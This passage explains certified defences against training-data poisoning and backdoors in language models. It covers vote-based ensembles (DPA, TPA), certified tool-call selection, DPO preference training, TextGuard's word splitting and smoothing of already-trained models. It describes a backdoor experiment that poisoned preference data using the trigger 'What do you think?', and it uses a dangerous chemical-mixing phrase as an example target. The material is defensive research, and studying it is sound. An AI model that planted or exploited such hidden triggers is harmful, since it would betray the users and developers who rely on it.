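The defender can fix this by using the smallest radius in the sequence as the radius of the whole text. An attack of size 2 can't change "Add", so the networks vote on the second token after the same opening as before. If the second token's radius is also at least 2, that token stays the same too, and so on to the end. All the networks have to continue from the token that won the vote, even if they voted for a different one. Any random sampling also has to be repeatable, so that networks with unchanged data give unchanged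 votes. As the text gets longer, its radius can shrink but can't grow.

The other reason is that many different texts are equally harmless. A household assistant might begin its cleaning advice with "You should" or "To sanitize", and an attacker gains nothing by changing one into the other. But changing "mix bleach with water" to "mix bleach with ammonia" could poison someone who follows the advice. Ghitu and Wicker therefore distinguish *stability*, which means no token changes, from *validity*, which means the attacker can't produce any output on a list of harmful ones. DPA's certificate covers stability. For validity, they introduce Targeted Partition Aggregation (TPA), which calculates how many votes an attacker must change to force one particular token.

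### Forcing a token

Suppose 20 networks vote on the next token after "mix bleach with":

| Token | Votes |
|---|---|
| water | 9 |
| cold | 8 |
| a | 2 |
| ammonia | 1 |

The attacker needs to change only one vote to replace "water" with "cold", so the stability radius is 0. Forcing "ammonia" is much harder, because it has to overtake both leaders. The attacker needs the fewest changes by repeatedly taking a vote from whichever token is ahead and giving it to "ammonia". The first vote comes from "water", which leaves "water" and "cold" with 8 each. Changing two more votes brings both down to 7, and another two bring them down to 6, level with "ammonia". If "ammonia" loses ties, the attacker must change a sixth vote, so the validity radius is 5.

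Comparing "ammonia" with only "water" would have given too low a number. Five switched votes would put "ammonia" ahead of "water" by 6 to 4, but "cold" would still lead with 8.

In general, let v_t be the number of votes for the target token t, and v_c the number for another token c. If t loses ties, an attacker who changes m votes can force t only if

Σ_c max(0, v_c − (v_t + m − 1)) ≤ m,

where the sum is over all the other tokens. The left-hand side counts the votes that the attacker must remove to bring every rival below the target's new total of v_t + m. The radius is one less than the smallest m that satisfies the condition. As in DPA, the calculation assumes that one changed training example is enough to control a network's vote.

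### Phrases and conversations

To certify against a harmful phrase, the defender repeats the count for each token in the phrase, with the earlier tokens already in place. Ghitu and Wicker take the smallest result as the radius for the phrase. This radius is valid but more conservative than necessary. An attacker who wants the whole phrase has to force every token in it, so the largest result is also a valid radius.

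The certificate covers only the exact wording that the defender listed, following a particular opening. "Mix bleach with ammonia" and "combine ammonia and bleach" are separate targets, and each needs a new calculation if the text before it changes. Even a long list of harmful outputs can miss the one the attacker wants.

Voting on every token is slow, because all the networks have to finish one token before any of them can start the next. Ghitu and Wicker also let each network write several tokens on its own and then vote on the whole phrase. With phrases of five tokens, checking validity takes about a fifth of the computation. But votes may split between phrases that mean the same thing. If nine networks write "I can't help with that" and nine write "I cannot help with that", the vote is tied. In experiments this splitting was limited, partly because later phrases tended to be standard refusals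 that many networks worded identically.

A conversation can make the attacker's task harder. If a user asks "Are you sure?" after a dangerous answer, the attack may succeed only if the model repeats the answer. The same poisoned dataset then has to change the outcome of both votes. Ghitu and Wicker adapt Chen and colleagues' collective certificates to this situation and use a mixed-integer linear program to bound how many responses one attack can change. They tested this on batches of 100 separate prompts rather than on conversations. The result guarantees that a certain share of the batch is safe, but it doesn't identify which prompts are safe.

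### Tool calls

Ghitu and Wicker's largest ensemble chose tools for an AI agent. They split 50,000 examples of requests, each calling for one of 150 tools, into 500 parts of 100, and fine-tuned a copy of OLMo-2-1B-Instruct, a model with about a billion parameters, on each part. They used LoRA, which trains a small set of additional parameters and leaves the original ones unchanged. They counted every valid tool call other than the ensemble's choice as harmful.

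The median response had a radius of 249, which is about 0.5% of the training examples and close to the maximum that 500 votes can certify. Ghitu and Wicker measure attacks by symmetric difference, so this covers 249 insertions or deletions, or 124 altered examples. For at least half of the responses, the vote must have been close to unanimous. The networks agreed this closely despite training on only 100 examples each, perhaps because they all started from the same pretrained model.

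That shared starting point also creates the main gap in the guarantee, because a backdoor planted in pretraining would be in all 500 networks and the certificate would not cover it. The ensemble also chose the right tool only 67% of the time, compared with 40% for the model without fine-tuning, so some certificates may protect a call to the wrong tool.

Training and deploying the ensemble took under two hours on one GPU, but each response took 150 seconds when the networks ran one after another, compared with 0.3 seconds for a single model. Running them in parallel could match the single model's speed if the defender had enough hardware. Training only the last three layers made responses up to 5.9 times faster, because the networks can share the earlier layers' computation, but it also lowered accuracy to 54% and the median radius to 163.

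### Preference training

Developers often fine-tune models on pairs of responses in which people have marked the better one. Ghitu and Wicker certified one such method, direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the model directly on the pairs. They split a public dataset of preferences about helpfulness and harmlessness into 20 parts and tested three models with one to four billion parameters. The table gives the range of results across the three models when the attacker can make one, five or nine changes to the data.

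| Guarantee | 1 change | 5 changes | 9 changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| First token stays the same (DPA) | 86–95% | 45–70% | 10–46% |
| First token stays the same (with a run-off vote) | 100% | 91–96% | 42–62% |
| Average number of opening tokens that stay the same (with a run-off vote) | 8.0–8.3 | 3.2–4.5 | 0.8–1.3 |
| First token can't become the harmful one (TPA) | 100% | 96–99% | 26–55% |
| Average number of tokens before the harmful response can continue (TPA) | 20–25 | 18–22 | 8–9 |

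The run-off vote is the second round from Run-Off Election. Even with it, the guarantee that about eight tokens (roughly half a sentence) stay the same holds only against a single changed example. With nine changed examples, the guarantee covers about one token.

Validity lasts longer, as the distinction between the two properties would suggest. Ghitu and Wicker used the dataset's own helpful but potentially unsafe responses as the harmful targets. They tested each token assuming that the model had already written the unsafe response up to that point, an assumption that favours the attacker. The collective version kept the average at 21 tokens or more with nine changes and certified the first token for 93% to 99% of prompts.

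Ghitu and Wicker conclude that supervised fine-tuning, which trains on example responses as in the tool-call test, is much more secure than DPO, but their experiments don't isolate the effect of the training method. The tool-call ensemble had 500 networks, so its radius could reach about 250, while the preference ensembles had 20 networks and could not exceed 10. The tasks and most of the models also differed. A fair test would use both methods to train the same model on the same task with the same number of parts.

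They also ran an actual backdoor attack on the preference data. It altered about 10% of the preferred responses to mention immigration, Trump, Starbucks or Tesla, with the trigger "What do you think?" at the end of the prompt. They measured success by how much more often the poisoned model mentioned the target than a clean model did. The strongest attacks on single models had success rates between 40% and 49%, which the ensemble reduced to below 6%. On Gemma2-2B, the success rate was at most 13% even without a defence.

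An attack on 10% of the data far exceeds what 20 votes can certify, since every network probably had poisoned examples in its part. The low success rate is therefore an empirical result, like those for DPA on photographs. Each network in the ensemble trained for 250 steps, compared with 5,000 for the single model, so it may have learned less about the attacker's target because it learned less from the data overall.

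### Splitting the words instead of the examples

When a model only classifies text, the defender can exploit the fact that a trigger is usually a few words long. *TextGuard* (Pei, Jia and colleagues, 2023) splits the words of every text among several networks, so a trigger word reaches only one of them even if it appears in thousands of training examples. Hammoudeh and Lowd's feature-splitting defence in the malware test works on the same principle.

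The defender hashes each word to one of m groups, so a given word always goes to the same group. For every training text, network j receives only the words in group j, along with the text's label. The defender sorts the words within each group by a fixed numbering, so their original order can't serve as a trigger. The defender splits and sorts a test text in the same way before the m networks vote.

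A trigger made of s different words can affect at most s networks, so the certificate follows from counting votes, as in DPA. Suppose five of seven networks classify a film review as "negative" and two as "positive". The radius is 1, so no single trigger word can change the answer, no matter how many reviews contain it.

The guarantee covers the trigger in both the training data and the test text, so it gives promise (c) when the attacker leaves the labels unchanged. If the attacker also changes labels, Pei and colleagues compare the result with a model trained on the texts without the trigger but *with the altered labels*, as RAB does. The proof allows for inserting trigger words and rearranging the text, but not for deleting or replacing other words.

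In 2023, Pei and colleagues tested one-word triggers, assuming the attacker had poisoned 10% of the training texts and changed their labels.

| Task | Training texts | TextGuard, certified accuracy | DPA and bagging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive or negative film reviews (SST-2) | 6,920 | 36% | 0% |
| Toxic or normal posts (HSOL) | 5,823 | 60% | 0% |
| News in four topics (AG's News) | 108,000 | 75% | 0% |

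DPA and bagging score zero because 10% of the data is hundreds or thousands of examples, far more than their voting can tolerate. However, their guarantees cover any change to a poisoned example, whereas TextGuard's requires the trigger to be short.

TextGuard's certified accuracy falls quickly as triggers get longer. With seven groups and no changed labels, its accuracy on HSOL was 83% without a trigger, and its certified accuracy was 64% against one word, 40% against two and 15% against three. Seven groups can't certify against a four-word trigger, because four words could change four of the seven votes. Using more groups leaves each network with fewer words to classify, and the average HSOL post has only 14 words, or two per group when there are seven.

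Changed labels reduce accuracy even without a trigger. When the attacker relabelled 30% of the HSOL training texts, accuracy without a trigger was only 39%, and certified accuracy against one word was 22%.

Pei and colleagues also built a version that has no guarantee. It keeps the words in order and gives every network the complete test text. This version was around 90% accurate and reduced the success rate of an attack that inserted a fixed sentence to between 1% and 19%. An attack that rephrased texts into a particular grammatical structure still succeeded 18% to 44% of the time.

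Splitting the words wouldn't work for a model that generates text. A network that sees a seventh of the words in arbitrary order may recognize an insult or a sports report, but it can't predict the next word.

### Models that arrive already trained

TPA and TextGuard, like other forms of certified training, don't protect a developer who downloads a model that is already poisoned. Fuzzed Randomized Smoothing, presented at ICLR 2025, is designed for this situation and doesn't require access to the poisoned training data. Ghitu and Wicker describe it as a combination of randomized smoothing, random changes to the text and Monte Carlo tree search, a procedure that explores the most promising options first. The search looks for the parts of a text where changes are most likely to affect the answer, and the defender concentrates the random changes there. The method also adds noise to the model's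 parameters.

Like all input smoothing, randomly changing only the text can't link the poisoned model's answer to a clean model's. Adding noise to the parameters can provide that link if the poisoning moved them only a short distance. With Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ on every parameter, the theorem of Cohen and colleagues covers changes with an L2 norm of up to σΦ⁻¹(pA). If σ is 0.01 and 99% of the noisy models agree, the limit is about 0.023. In a model with 100 million parameters, shifting each one by just 0.00001 produces a change with an L2 norm of 0.1. A developer who has only the downloaded model can't measure how far the attacker moved it, so the guarantee depends on an assumption the developer can't check directly.
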